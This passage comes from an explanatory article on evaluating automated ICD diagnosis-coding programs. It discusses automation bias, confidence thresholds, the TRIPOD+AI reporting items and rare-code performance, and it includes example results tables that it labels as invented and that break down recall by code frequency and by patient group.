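A human reviewer may not catch the omission. In an experiment with clinicians, *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that hiding a program's uncertain predictions reduced the harm from bad advice overall but led clinicians to miss more cases. Coders might likewise assume that no suggestion means there is nothing to code.

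*RadAnnotate* (2026), a study of software that labels findings in radiology reports, presents its results better by giving the number of accepted and reviewed cases and a score for each set. One type of finding never reached the required accuracy, so the researchers sent every report predicted to contain it to a person for review. A coding program could treat rare codes the same way, but the rule only works when the program predicts the rare code.

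Thresholds can also miss their accuracy targets on new data. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, one method with a threshold chosen for 97% accuracy reached only 94.2% on held-out answers, so its error rate was nearly twice the target. A threshold for rare codes would be chosen using far fewer cases and could miss its target by more.

### What the TRIPOD+AI guideline asks for

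*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists 27 items that studies of medical prediction models should report. The checklist refers to a model with one outcome, such as whether a patient has a disease. The right-hand column applies several of its items to a program that predicts thousands of codes.

| What researchers should report | What this could mean for ICD coding |
|---|---|
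| Performance with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups | Intervals for each frequency band and patient group |
| The number of outcome events in each analysis | Test positives for each band and group |
| Why the study is large enough | The smallest gap the test could detect |
| How they chose any thresholds | Whether one threshold applies to all codes |
| Whether they assessed the outcome consistently across groups | Whether coders record diagnoses equally completely for each group |
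| Any methods for class imbalance, and any recalibration afterward | How training treated rare codes, and whether the scores are still calibrated |

These items cover most of what a reader needs to judge a comparison between patient groups. But the checklist doesn't tell researchers how to test a model, and Collins and colleagues state that it is not a tool for judging a study's quality. A paper could satisfy the item on subgroups by reporting the model's overall micro-F1 for women and for men, with confidence intervals, without reporting anything about rare codes.

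Wang follows the TRIPOD+AI reporting guideline and includes a table of subgroups with the number of admissions and patients in each. The table gives F1 scores without confidence intervals, although the guideline recommends them. In another table, the program outperforms a baseline in 20 of the 21 ICD-10 chapters. One of those 20, the chapter on conditions around birth, has only four recorded codes in the test notes. The table includes this count, so readers can disregard that result.

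Other research on clinical text often neglects fairness too. *Performance of large language models for extracting clinical data*, a 2026 review, checked nine studies of breast cancer pathology reports against TRIPOD+AI. Only one fully reported how it dealt with fairness, and six did not mention fairness.

### An example of a more informative results table

The numbers in the two tables below are invented for illustration. The tables describe a program tested on 20,000 notes with the full set of diagnosis codes. Recall and precision are percentages, with 95% Wilson intervals in brackets. A false positive counts toward the band of the predicted code.

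| Training examples per code | Codes in band | Codes with a test positive | Test positives | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 800 | 600 | 700 | 10.0 (8.0–12.4) | 20.0 (16.1–24.5) |
| 1 to 10 | 10,000 | 3,500 | 5,000 | 20.0 (18.9–21.1) | 25.0 (23.7–26.4) |
| 11 to 100 | 3,000 | 2,900 | 20,000 | 40.0 (39.3–40.7) | 40.0 (39.3–40.7) |
| 101 to 1,000 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 75,000 | 55.0 (54.6–55.4) | 55.0 (54.6–55.4) |
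| More than 1,000 | 250 | 250 | 180,000 | 70.0 (69.8–70.2) | 72.0 (71.8–72.2) |

The second table reports recall separately for two patient groups. Group B accounts for 3% of the test positives in every band, so both groups have the same mix of common and rare codes.

| Training examples per code | Recall, group A | Found in group B | Recall, group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 (8.0–12.5) | 2 of 21 | 9.5 (2.7–28.9) |
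| 1 to 10 | 20.1 (19.0–21.3) | 24 of 150 | 16.0 (11.0–22.7) |
| 11 to 100 | 40.2 (39.5–40.9) | 204 of 600 | 34.0 (30.3–37.9) |
| 101 to 1,000 | 55.0 (54.7–55.4) | 1,215 of 2,250 | 54.0 (51.9–56.1) |
| More than 1,000 | 70.0 (69.8–70.2) | 3,780 of 5,400 | 70.0 (68.8–71.2) |

A conventional paper might report only this program's micro-F1, which is 63.5%. The first table also shows that the program finds only a fifth of the cases for codes with one to ten training examples. Of the 10,000 codes in that group, 6,500 never appear in the test set, so the test can't measure recall for any of them.

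Pooled over all codes, recall is nearly equal, at 62.8% in group A and 62.0% in group B. Within the band of codes with 11 to 100 training examples, however, the groups differ by six points, a gap unlikely to be due to chance. For codes with one to ten examples, the gap is four points, but group B has only 150 positives, so the true gap could be zero or as large as ten points. Codes with no training examples have only 21 positives in the test, too few to support any conclusion.

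In a real study, the intervals should come from resampling patients and would be somewhat wider than these. The researchers should also publish the number of cases found and missed for each code and group, as far as privacy rules allow. Others could then pool the counts across hospitals, which is the only way to learn much about a code with two or three cases at each hospital.
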